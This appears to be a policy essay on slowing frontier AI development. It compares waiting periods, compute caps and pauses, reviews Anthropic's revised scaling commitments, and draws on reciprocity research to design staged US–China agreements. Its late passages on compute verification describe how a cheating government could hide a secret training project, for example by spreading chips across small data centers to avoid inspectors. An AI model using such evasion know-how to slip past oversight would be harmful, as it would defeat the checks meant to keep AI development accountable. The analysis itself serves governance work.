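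The forecast without any slowdown is also very uncertain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI is slower to learn which experimental gains will carry over to real use. That change alone moves the date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is far larger than the delay from any waiting period in the table, so the estimates are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

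A cap on research computing would slow AI development much more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies spend no more than a set share of their computing power on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent.

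Whether a cap on research computing beats a waiting period depends partly on what is driving progress. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, attributed about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If he is right, the case for a cap is stronger. elifland and romeo (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of a waiting period come later.

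A full pause gives up the most and is the easiest to explain. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The paper also includes a stricter kind of waiting period, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Nine months is about twenty times as long as Anthropic's wait.

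The main options compare as follows:

| Restraint | What the developer gives up | What a rival can see | How easily the developer can reverse it | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | An earlier release of its next model | An announcement, and later a release date | It can start training at any time, but can't recover the weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Early use of each new model in research | Very little without inside access | By an internal decision | 2 to 4 weeks |
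| 60 to 90-day waiting period | The same for much longer | More if a regulator enforces it | Easily if voluntary, slowly if it is law | 2 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on research computing | Most of its capability research | Audited shares of computing power | Quickly, by moving chips back to research | About a year |
| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy and control over bad news | The evaluators' findings | By withdrawing their access | None directly |
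| Full pause | All capability research while it lasts | More than with partial limits, if inspectors have access | By a single order | Up to about the length of the pause |

The frontier as a whole would slow down less if only one company adopted a measure.

### Choosing costs that the rival cares about

A restraint can be expensive without reassuring anyone. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two ways for a developer to find more computing power for safety research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. In one of Gan's calibrations, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best policy tested that also cuts capability research.

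For a developer concerned only with safety, taking computing power from customers may be nearly as good. But a rival worried about falling behind would see a company that had given up revenue and was advancing as fast as ever. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, the company serves more customers and may even earn more, but its lead grows more slowly or shrinks. Since an exploitative developer wants to keep its lead, a cap should be much harder to fake than a loss of revenue, provided that the rival can check it.

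Checking that a company is keeping to its waiting period requires an account of what all its chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this is true even of restraints that never mention computing power. A company could observe the waiting period on every chip that auditors watch and break it on chips they don't know about. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, each company would log its computing jobs, sort them into capability research and other work, and publish the totals after an outside audit.

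In the longer web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks describing perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. They concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, but executives might still lie, and staff might stretch the definition of safety work without quite lying. Beijing would also have to believe the auditor, and would be harder to persuade than OpenAI or Google.

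Embedded evaluators could do part of this checking, as Amodei intends. Accepting them also shows that a company is willing to be watched, since a developer with something to hide would usually avoid having them.

### When restraint serves the one who restrains

Developers often have other reasons for doing what looks like restraint. A company may delay a training run because the data center isn't ready, or hold back a finished model because its filters against misuse don't work. Withholding a model can also protect a lead, since competitors have nothing to copy while the company keeps using it internally. Such restraint can still improve safety, but it gives a rival little evidence of good intentions, because an exploitative company would do the same.

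Readers raised this suspicion as soon as Amodei announced the pretraining delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time refining the resulting models, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a bigger sacrifice. The second commenter also suspected that Chinese companies were falling behind and noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount. If so, Anthropic paused at a time when losing six weeks would set it back less than usual, which would be prudent but would make the delay weaker evidence of restraint.

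Investors do not appear to have seen the measures as a sacrifice either. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent that morning. This is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, the rise gives outsiders no sign of a sacrifice that only a trustworthy company would make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a mixed view of Anthropic's wider claim to have given up revenue and lead for its mission, saying that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term.

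Restraint can be credible even when it is self-interested. If a developer slows down because it fears losing control of its own models, a rival can expect it to stay slow for as long as it is afraid, which may be a better basis for an agreement than generosity. The developer has to show that this fear is its real motive, and publishing the test results or incidents that caused the delay helps. Amodei said that no security incident caused Anthropic's delay and that the company was holding itself to a higher standard. If true, this is to Anthropic's credit, but it leaves a skeptic with less evidence to examine.

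Tying restraint to a safety test can create a similar problem. Safety-case-based pacing would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if it can't. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Because companies would be under strong pressure to continue, he expects them to carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". A rival would have little reason to count that as restraint.

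### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic publicly committed to restraining itself in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It would pause training or delay deployment whenever its models were advancing faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did, except in extreme emergencies such as a rogue state's reckless AI program. The October 2024 version added a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

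In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general promise to stop alone. Its new policy described delaying development if Anthropic believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, and the calculations about one company slowing down alone mostly support it. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and a competitor deciding whether to rely on its next promise will notice that it revised this one as the race became closer and more expensive.

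The conditions that replaced the old promise also require much judgment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the July 2026 version of the policy, which Anthropic meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In early November Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report on the company that it already had. METR estimated that progress was about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a company and its critics can reasonably disagree about whether it has reached a threshold of two, and a company acting in bad faith can exploit the uncertainty.

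A limit on the share of computing power used for research would leave less room for argument, though someone would still have to decide which work counts. Dean and Larsen want companies to report that share in documents where false statements carry legal liability, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic is now a listed company, so investors could sue over a materially misleading figure. That would bind Anthropic to report the share truthfully, but only a contract or a law could stop it from raising the limit the next quarter and truthfully announcing the change.

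## Reading the rival's reply and answering it

Once a leader begins to restrain itself, it may have only a few months to judge whether the rival is responding. Laboratory experiments and Cold War records both suggest that a receptive rival can be won over, but the records also suggest that it will probably respond slowly and give back less than it received. Such a response may at first look no different from a refusal.

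### GRIT in the laboratory

In 1968 the psychologists Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick turned Osgood's plan into a game. Students repeatedly chose how much of their stock to keep as missiles and how much to convert to factories, and each did best by staying armed while the opponent disarmed. Some students played each other. Others unknowingly played against a fixed strategy that either matched their last move or disarmed slightly further than they had. Students cooperated more with both strategies than with real opponents, and disarming slightly further had at most a small advantage over matching.

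Ten years later the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence on Osgood's rules and found support for most of them. The most useful comparison for a first mover comes from *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, in which Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors and had each play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time for the first ten rounds, played GRIT, tit-for-tat (copying the person's previous move) or unconditional cooperation for the next ten, and always cooperated for the last ten. Only GRIT made people respond cooperatively, and it worked on competitors as well as cooperators.

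In these experiments GRIT involved words as well as moves. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people play against a simulated opponent. In the control condition the opponent kept cooperating half the time. In the GRIT condition it announced a conciliatory strategy, carried it out, and sometimes retaliated. Tit-for-tat may have done worse in 1983 than matching had in 1968 because someone who has just watched ten rounds of erratic play may defect out of caution, and tit-for-tat responds with a defection that seems to justify the caution. A GRIT player announces that it will cooperate and then does so, which gives the other person a reason to try again. Unconditional cooperation gives no such reason, because people can exploit it without retaliation.

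Later experiments had similar results, but they were small. In *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms Race* (1996), both types of player again responded cooperatively to GRIT, but with only 40 subjects the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. Another experiment, with 120 subjects, found no benefit from adding tit-for-tat to GRIT.

Laboratory evidence for Kydd's model of reassurance, in which a well-chosen first step builds trust, is more mixed. Signals affected behavior in the predicted direction, but people cooperated significantly less often than predicted. Reassurance also depended heavily on how much people already trusted each other, and it could fail entirely when they were afraid. In a version of the arms race game that allowed surprise attacks, some players attacked out of fear even with virtually no chance of success.

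The competitors' response to GRIT is the most encouraging result for anyone planning to restrain an AI project first, since it suggests that even a competitive rival may cooperate. But the players in these prisoner's dilemmas saw their opponent's move after every round and answered only for themselves. They could lose only points, and none could win the whole contest with one well-timed defection. A government may learn about a rival's training run months late, and has to persuade its own ministries, companies and public before it can reply.

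### How the great powers answered each other

Political scientists have looked for reciprocity between real governments in news reports. Coders score each reported act of one government toward another on a scale from hostile to cooperative, then combine the scores for each week or month. If Soviet behavior toward the United States improves after American behavior does, and earlier Soviet behavior cannot account for the improvement, that is evidence of reciprocity.

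In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) applied this method to relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, using three sets of event data. They found that the three countries reciprocated, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". In a reanalysis, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) described each country's behavior as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine.

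A stripped-down version of their statistical model shows how routine can hide a reply. Let the rival's cooperation this month equal *b* times its own cooperation last month plus *c* times the first mover's, so that *b* measures routine and *c* measures reciprocity. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.2, and that the first mover makes a concession worth 10 and maintains it. The rival gives back 2 in the first month, 3.2 in the second and 3.9 in the third, and eventually levels off at

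10c / (1 − b) = 5.

A first mover that judged the result after one month would see a fifth of its concession returned and might give up on a rival that would later have returned half.

Cooperation may be possible even if the rival reciprocates only partially. Goldstein (1995), in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, used the Cold War findings to build a model of relations between the United States and China. In the model, partial reciprocity was "surprisingly effective" in making cooperation possible across several kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

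Some governments exploit concessions and give way to pressure. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, call this bullying and found both it and reciprocity in weekly data from the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. Restraining first would make a bullying rival behave worse. Governments may also ignore minor acts. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, estimated how much hostility the United States and the Soviet Union would tolerate before retaliating. Lebovic studied conflict, but a government that overlooks small provocations may overlook small concessions too.

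These studies are better evidence than student games that rival governments can influence each other. However, they cover only what reporters could see, such as visits, speeches, treaties and troop movements. A secret training run would be missing from the data, just as secret weapons programs were. Two governments may also become more conciliatory at the same time because of a third event, such as another great power's actions. The event counts therefore give modest reason to expect that Beijing would respond in some way to a sustained American pause, but they provide little evidence about whether Chinese developers would slow their research.

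### How a leader can misread the reply

People judge a partial reply very differently depending on which side their country was on. Quek and Yeung (2026), in *Deescalating a Trade War*, asked 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese in 2023 to imagine a future trade war between their countries. One country removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods, and the other then replied. The percentages below are those who approved of how their own country handled the situation:

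| Reply | Americans, US moved first | Chinese, China moved first | Americans, US replied | Chinese, China replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 79 | 76 | 72 | 77 |
| $50 billion | 63 | 67 | 69 | 84 |
| Nothing | 60 | 63 | 45 | 70 |

People disliked a half-sized reply almost as much as no reply when their country had moved first, but when their country was replying, they were about as happy to return half as the full amount. So a partial reply, which the Cold War evidence suggests a leader should expect, could look like a failure to the leader's own public and fair to the rival's. Quek and Yeung suggest this may be because people take the signals they send more seriously than those they receive. Tariffs can at least be measured in dollars, but two governments comparing a postponed training run with a cap on research computing would not agree on what counted as half.

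Silence is also ambiguous because a willing government may need time to reply. Suppose the first mover thinks there is an even chance that its rival is willing to respond. If 70 percent of willing rivals and 95 percent of unwilling ones would still be silent after a month, silence for that long lowers the chance only to 42 percent. If 20 percent of willing rivals and 90 percent of unwilling ones would still be silent after six months, it falls to 18 percent. The first mover therefore learns little from silence until a willing rival would normally have answered. It should also check that no reply has come through a private channel.

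A late reply can do harm. If the leader gives up waiting and returns to full speed just as the rival begins to hold back, the rival sees the leader answer its concession by accelerating. The rival may then speed up too, and the leader will conclude that it was right to give up.

The rival may also reply in another field. China could answer an American pause in training by easing its controls on rare earth exports, and American officials who were watching only data centers might not recognize this as an answer. Osgood, who wanted concessions from several fields, would have counted it. The concession would be a sign of goodwill, but it would not slow Chinese AI or make a longer American pause safer.

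A leader can make the opposite mistake and see a reply where there isn't one. Chinese developers might release fewer models because they were short of chips. If American officials took this for restraint, they might extend their own pause and then feel cheated when the chips arrived and the releases resumed. Restraint is easier to recognize if the rival announces it beforehand, since shortages seldom begin on an announced date. But a government that sees a shortage coming could present it as a concession.

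People who agree on what happened may still disagree about what it means. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, used survey experiments to test how people interpret costly gestures of reassurance from another country. The people who needed reassurance least revised their views most, so the gestures tended to drive hawks and doves further apart.

Bayes' rule can produce this result if the two groups disagree about what an exploitative rival would do. For example, a dove might start out 60 percent confident that the rival is trustworthy and a hawk 20 percent, while both think 90 percent of trustworthy rivals would make a certain gesture. The dove thinks 30 percent of exploitative rivals would make it too, while the hawk thinks 80 percent would. After the gesture, the dove's confidence rises to 82 percent and the hawk's to only 22 percent, so the gap between them grows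 from 40 points to 60. To persuade hawks, a government needs to do something that they think an exploitative rival would refuse to do.

Officials usually make these judgments in groups, and groups may be slower to change their minds. In a large experiment by Kertzer and coauthors, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less when they received new information.

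### Why tit-for-tat needs some forgiveness

If either side makes mistakes, two players who both follow strict tit-for-tat, each matching the other's last move, will lose much of what they could gain from cooperating, even though the rule seems fair.

The usual textbook payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma are T = 5 for racing alone, R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for mutual racing and S = 0 for restraint alone. Both players show restraint until one races, either by accident or because it wrongly believes the other has raced. The other retaliates in the next round, when the first has already returned to restraint. The first then retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating. While this lasts, each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5.

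Another mistake ends the alternation, but it is equally likely to restore mutual restraint or to start mutual racing. In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in mutual restraint, a quarter in mutual racing and half taking turns, so each averages

¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2.5 = 2.25.

The two sides would do just as well by tossing coins. As long as some mistakes occur, their frequency doesn't change the long-run average, only how soon the trouble starts. If each side errs in 1 percent of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. If each errs in 20 percent, which may be more realistic for governments guessing at each other's secret research, it comes in about the third round.

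The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a remedy in 1992 called *generous tit-for-tat*. A player always answers restraint with restraint, but forgives a defection with probability

min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)).

With these payoffs the first expression is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2, so the player should forgive one defection in three. Each expression rules out one way of exploiting a forgiving player. A rival that cheats once and then returns to restraint gains T − R = 2, and loses R − S = 3 in the next round if the player retaliates. To deter this, the player must retaliate at least 2/3 of the time, so it can forgive at most 1/3 of the time. A rival that cheats in every round gains by doing so only if the player forgives more than half the time.

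A little forgiveness recovers nearly everything lost to mistakes. If each side errs in 1 percent of rounds, two generous players average about 2.97.

Another remedy is contrition, in which a side that defected by accident accepts one round of retaliation without answering it. Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod found in 1995 that both generosity and contrition cope well with errors in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But contrition helps only if the side at fault knows it was at fault. If the leader mistakes a Chinese data center serving customers for one training a new model, neither government thinks it has anything to make up for.

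### When one defection could decide the contest

Forgiveness does little harm in this game because the victim of a defection loses only a few points and another round always follows. Under the formula, the safe amount of forgiveness shrinks as the payoff for racing alone, T, grows, and it reaches zero at T = 6 if the other payoffs are unchanged. If T is any higher, even certain retaliation for one round would not deter a rival from cheating once.

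An AI breakthrough could also end the game before the victim has a chance to retaliate. Suppose each defection gives the cheater a 10 percent chance of winning outright, and the first retaliation removes the danger. Under strict tit-for-tat, the cheater has a 10 percent chance of winning before the victim responds. If the victim forgives one defection in three, the cheater may get several attempts, and its overall chance rises to

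0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 1/3) ≈ 14 percent.

Forgiveness increases the danger, but most of the danger comes from the first defection, which strict tit-for-tat doesn't prevent either. No rule for responding to the rival can protect a leader from a move that decides the contest immediately. The leader's only protection against such a move is the part of its lead it keeps in reserve, which must be large enough to cover the most the rival could do between reviews.

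With that protection in place, the leader can forgive according to the size of the breach. After asking for an explanation, it might overlook a late report or an honest dispute about whether a project counts as capability research. It should not forgive a large hidden training run even once. It can also make its retaliation smaller than the offense. If each side answers with 80 percent of what it has just suffered, a breach of size 10 leads to responses of 8, 6.4 and 5.1, and the tenth response is only about 1.

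### Settling beforehand what counts as a reply

A leader that waits for the reply before deciding how to interpret it will be tempted to see what it hoped or feared to see. It is better to write the criteria down before announcing the first act of restraint. For an American pause directed at China, they might look like this:

| What China does | How to count it | American response |
|---|---|---|
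| Starts a comparable limit that outsiders can check | Full reply | Take the next, larger step |
| Starts a smaller limit, or sets dates for talks about one | Partial reply | Keep to the present level until the next review |
| Makes a concession in another field | Goodwill | Return it in that field, without extending the pause |
| Releases fewer models and gives no reason | Not yet a reply | Ask for an explanation and keep to the schedule |
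| Does nothing by the deadline | No reply | Return to the normal pace, as announced |
| Speeds up, or hides a large training run | Defection | Resume at once |

Washington should not publish this table as a list of demands, because Osgood advised inviting a reply without requiring one. It could privately give Beijing a few examples of steps it would welcome, which would make a misunderstanding less likely and still let Beijing present its response as its own idea. Officials should tell the public from the start that they expect a partial reply, smaller than the American concession. Otherwise, they may have to defend a fairly good result as though it were a defeat.

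The deadline has to give a willing rival time to act without using up the leader's reserve. With a six-month lead, that means three months of full pause or six at half pace. If Beijing would need four or five months to agree on an answer, six months at half pace is the better choice, even though a full pause would be more impressive. The United States could ask privately after one month whether a reply was coming, look for a dated commitment after three, and decide by the end of the fifth whether to continue, leaving the sixth for restarting work. It should decide sooner if Beijing unmistakably defects, but not because of a hostile speech.

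Officials who designed the initiative will want it to have worked, and those who opposed it will be quick to declare it a failure, so neither group should judge China's response alone. Before the pause begins, intelligence analysts and AI specialists of differing views could each estimate how likely a willing rival and an exploitative one would be to take each step in the table. They should write down their estimates before discussing them, since groups are slow to abandon a first impression. When China acts, they would apply these estimates, and anyone who wanted to change a number would have to explain why.

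A company that has restrained itself can't assess a foreign government's reply this way, because it lacks the necessary intelligence data. It can more easily judge other companies' replies, particularly if all the companies let the same outside auditor examine their computing records. The auditor could report only whether each company had met the agreed criterion by the agreed date, so no company would have to reveal its research to a competitor.

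## Turning restraint into an offer of mutual commitments

A rival that reciprocates restraint can still change its mind later. To make the arrangement last, the two sides have to agree on what each will give up and in what order, how each will check on the other, and what would release them from their promises. Two detailed drafts of such an agreement for AI differ greatly on these terms.

One example is Plan A, the US–China deal at the center of *AI 2040*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The two governments reach the deal in 2029 and move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. They then let AI improve under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate for both. Existing companies keep training and selling models, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at about the level of the best human experts,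 and AIs of that level spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

The other draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Lifland cites the draft as an example of what he calls Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but the limit for new ones is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose training took about four times as many operations as the limit allows.

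| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on new models | A shared ceiling that both countries raise together | No training above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research | Public, with regulators slowing the riskier work | Banned where it leads toward superintelligence or would defeat verification |
| Chips | Production continues under joint control | Production continues, but any large group of chips must be in a monitored facility |
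| Intended length | Until about 2040 | Possibly decades |

Under either plan, the United States gives up its lead, as Scher and colleagues concede. China gives up the chance to overtake it, and both countries give up much of their secrecy. Neither plan is likely to start with its full limits in place. Plan A depends on monitoring equipment that, according to Astral Codex Ten, would take one or two years to prepare. Scher and colleagues think their limits would work if governments adopted them today and initially gave inspectors physical access to the chips. They see no political will for that yet, so they would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the more burdensome limits as support grows.

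### Stages small enough to survive a betrayal

Exchanging restraint in stages limits what either side can lose by trusting the other. If one side keeps to a limit while the other secretly works at full speed, the honest side loses

(1 − s) × t months,

where s is its own pace as a fraction of normal and t is the time from the start of the breach until it is back at full speed. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and wants to keep three months in reserve, so it can afford to lose three. It might propose these stages:

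| Stage | Pace of each side | Checks | Longest breach, including a month to respond | Most the honest side can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Each declares its large data centers and admits visitors | – | Some secrecy |
| 2 | 80 percent | Audit every three months | 4 months | 0.8 months |
| 3 | 50 percent | Audit every two months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 4 | Full pause | Constant monitoring that finds a breach within a month | 2 months | 2 months |

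The United States could survive being cheated once at any of these stages. But if it paused fully with only the quarterly audits of stage 2, it could lose four months to cheating, so better checks have to come before deeper restraint. A government cheated at stages 2, 3 and 4 would lose 4.3 months in total, so before trying again after a breach, it has to work out how much more time it can lose.

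If the United States cheated, its lead over China could grow from six months to as much as eight. China could probably accept that while AI is improving steadily. But if an eight-month lead would let the United States disable China's defenses, even stage 3 would be too risky for China. The closer either side gets to such a breakthrough, the smaller the stages have to be, and eventually no useful stage is small enough. This is a strong reason to start the exchange early.

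The stages shouldn't end on a known date either. If both governments know when cooperation will end, each has a reason to cheat just beforehand, since it has no later cooperation to lose. Regular reviews reduce this temptation if both governments still have something to gain after each one.

### When an equal slowdown favors the leader

If China is six months behind and both countries slow to half speed, China needs twelve months to reach the current American level, and if both stop, it never gets there. An equal slowdown that seems fair in Washington would therefore keep China behind for longer than the race would. In a forum post, alesziegler sees no good reason for Chinese leaders to accept a subordinate position, given how many technologies China has caught up in since 1990. He or she thinks any deal would have to set the same ceiling for both countries.

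A common ceiling solves this problem because the leader stops at it while the follower catches up. If the ceiling were the present American level, China would reach it in six months. Plan A goes further and makes all AI research public, so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up. Astral Codex Ten calls the result an "enforced tie" and argues that China would accept it because China is losing.

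China may not believe that it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. It notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else, and doubts that such a confident power would feel it needed one of the most invasive deals in history. Kokotajlo replies that if China were catching up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more. So a deal is probably most likely when both governments fear they could lose.

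Some people would extend the American lead before negotiating. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends a larger lead to buy time and increase US leverage, along with faster development of verification technology. But the lead is useful as leverage only if Washington is prepared to give it up. A larger lead would give China more to gain from a tie, but it would also give the United States more to lose by granting one, and China would see the gap growing before it saw any offer.

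The leader can also offer to share technology in exchange for restraint. Under Plan A, everyone in the world could use the resulting AIs, and other countries that joined would receive data centers and a share of the wealth. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These benefits differ in how easily the giver can take them back. An American company could cut off a Chinese customer's access to a model within a day, but chips already in China would be much harder to recover, and a published algorithm could not be taken back at all. In the early stages, the United States should therefore offer mainly access to models. It should wait to share research until verification works well, because published research would also help any secret project.

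### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Until the follower catches up, it has to worry about what the leader will do with its advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), who work at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine how the United States could reassure its rivals. They use "restraint" to mean acquiring very powerful AI without using it to threaten another country's survival, rather than slowing down. They argue that this would serve American interests because a rival that feared for its survival might attack first.

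They give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. The United States would be making it now, under pressures that might not matter once it had overwhelming power. Its intentions could also change, because new people took office or because power changed the people already there, so even a rival that completely trusted today's president would have reason to worry.

Most costly signals don't solve this problem. Leaving chips idle for a month may show that a developer wants a slowdown, but not how its government would treat a defeated rival. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, because it can exploit its advantage later. It would therefore make any upfront sacrifice that a peaceful state would make. Public promises constrain a government only if breaking them would hurt it, and American voters might not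 punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word addresses the problem more directly. Patell and Guest suggest placing many American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The expected loss has to exceed the gains from attacking. If Washington valued those gains at $2 trillion and saw an 80 percent chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to be worth at least $2.5 trillion to it. Rapid AI-driven growth could make even that sum relatively small, so the paper suggests that the deposit might have to grow with the economy. It also mentions prized historical artifacts, since AI can't make more of them. The United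 States might still recover the deposit by force, though it would have to strike the host at the same time as the rival.

Another approach is to remove the ability to attack. Developers could train American models to respect other countries' sovereignty, or engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to aggression. But nobody can yet make AI systems reliably refuse to help with attacks, and a rival would have to be sure that no unrestricted copy existed. A model without obviously threatening abilities might also help invent a weapon through ordinary research.

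The measures available today are more modest. Patell and Guest discuss regular diplomacy, officials with a record of moderation, more oversight of secret weapons programs and a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force. The wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 war powers bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no service members and be over within a week.

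None of these measures alone would reassure a government that was certain the United States was about to gain total superiority and meant to use it. But governments are seldom that certain, and Patell and Guest think several measures together might keep a rival from attacking. A rival that expected to catch up would need reassurance only until it did. This makes a shared ceiling more valuable, because it limits how long China has to rely on American promises.

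### Looking for a secret project

Both plans rely on chips for verification because chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Inspectors at the factories would record where each new chip goes. To find chips already sold, governments would use customer records, electricity consumption and intelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, put the initial cost of the verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

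Inspectors then have to know whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design, in which devices record the traffic between machines. The company commits to a record of the work before it knows which parts the inspectors will check. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the work on isolated computers. If the results don't match, the chips were doing something other than the work the company recorded.

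Random checks can catch large-scale cheating even when they cover very little of the work. If inspectors repeat one job in a thousand, a company that falsifies N jobs is caught with probability

1 − 0.999ᴺ.

For 1,000 false jobs this is 63 percent, and for 5,000 it is over 99 percent. Training a frontier model would take far more.

Plan S adds checks on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

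None of this equipment can monitor a chip that nobody has found. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that a serious effort could make large data centers verifiable within a few years, but that mobile devices and weapons would be much harder to verify. Inspectors also can't observe a researcher's ideas, and they may not recognize that a small experiment is important.

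Suppose American officials see a 20 percent chance that China has a secret project, and an inspection would find one 70 percent of the time. The inspection can come back clean because there is no project, which has a probability of 80 percent, or because inspectors missed one, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent. After a clean inspection, the chance of a secret project is

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.80) ≈ 7 percent.

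A second clean inspection using independent methods would lower the chance to about 2 percent. A repeat inspection of the same places with the same instruments might miss the same project again, so the chance would stay close to 7 percent.

The 70 percent figure is the weak part of this calculation, because a government that intends to cheat will choose the kind of project inspectors are worst at finding. It could spread its chips among many small data centers that each use little power and train one model across all of them. If inspectors would find such a project only 20 percent of the time, a clean inspection lowers the estimated chance of cheating from 20 percent to 17 percent.

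Better algorithms make small projects more dangerous every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

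The same trend would undermine the limits in Plan S. The plan allows up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At half their rated speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. After four years of threefold annual improvements, they could train an equally capable model in nine days. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips, although they say research bans are normally a bad idea.

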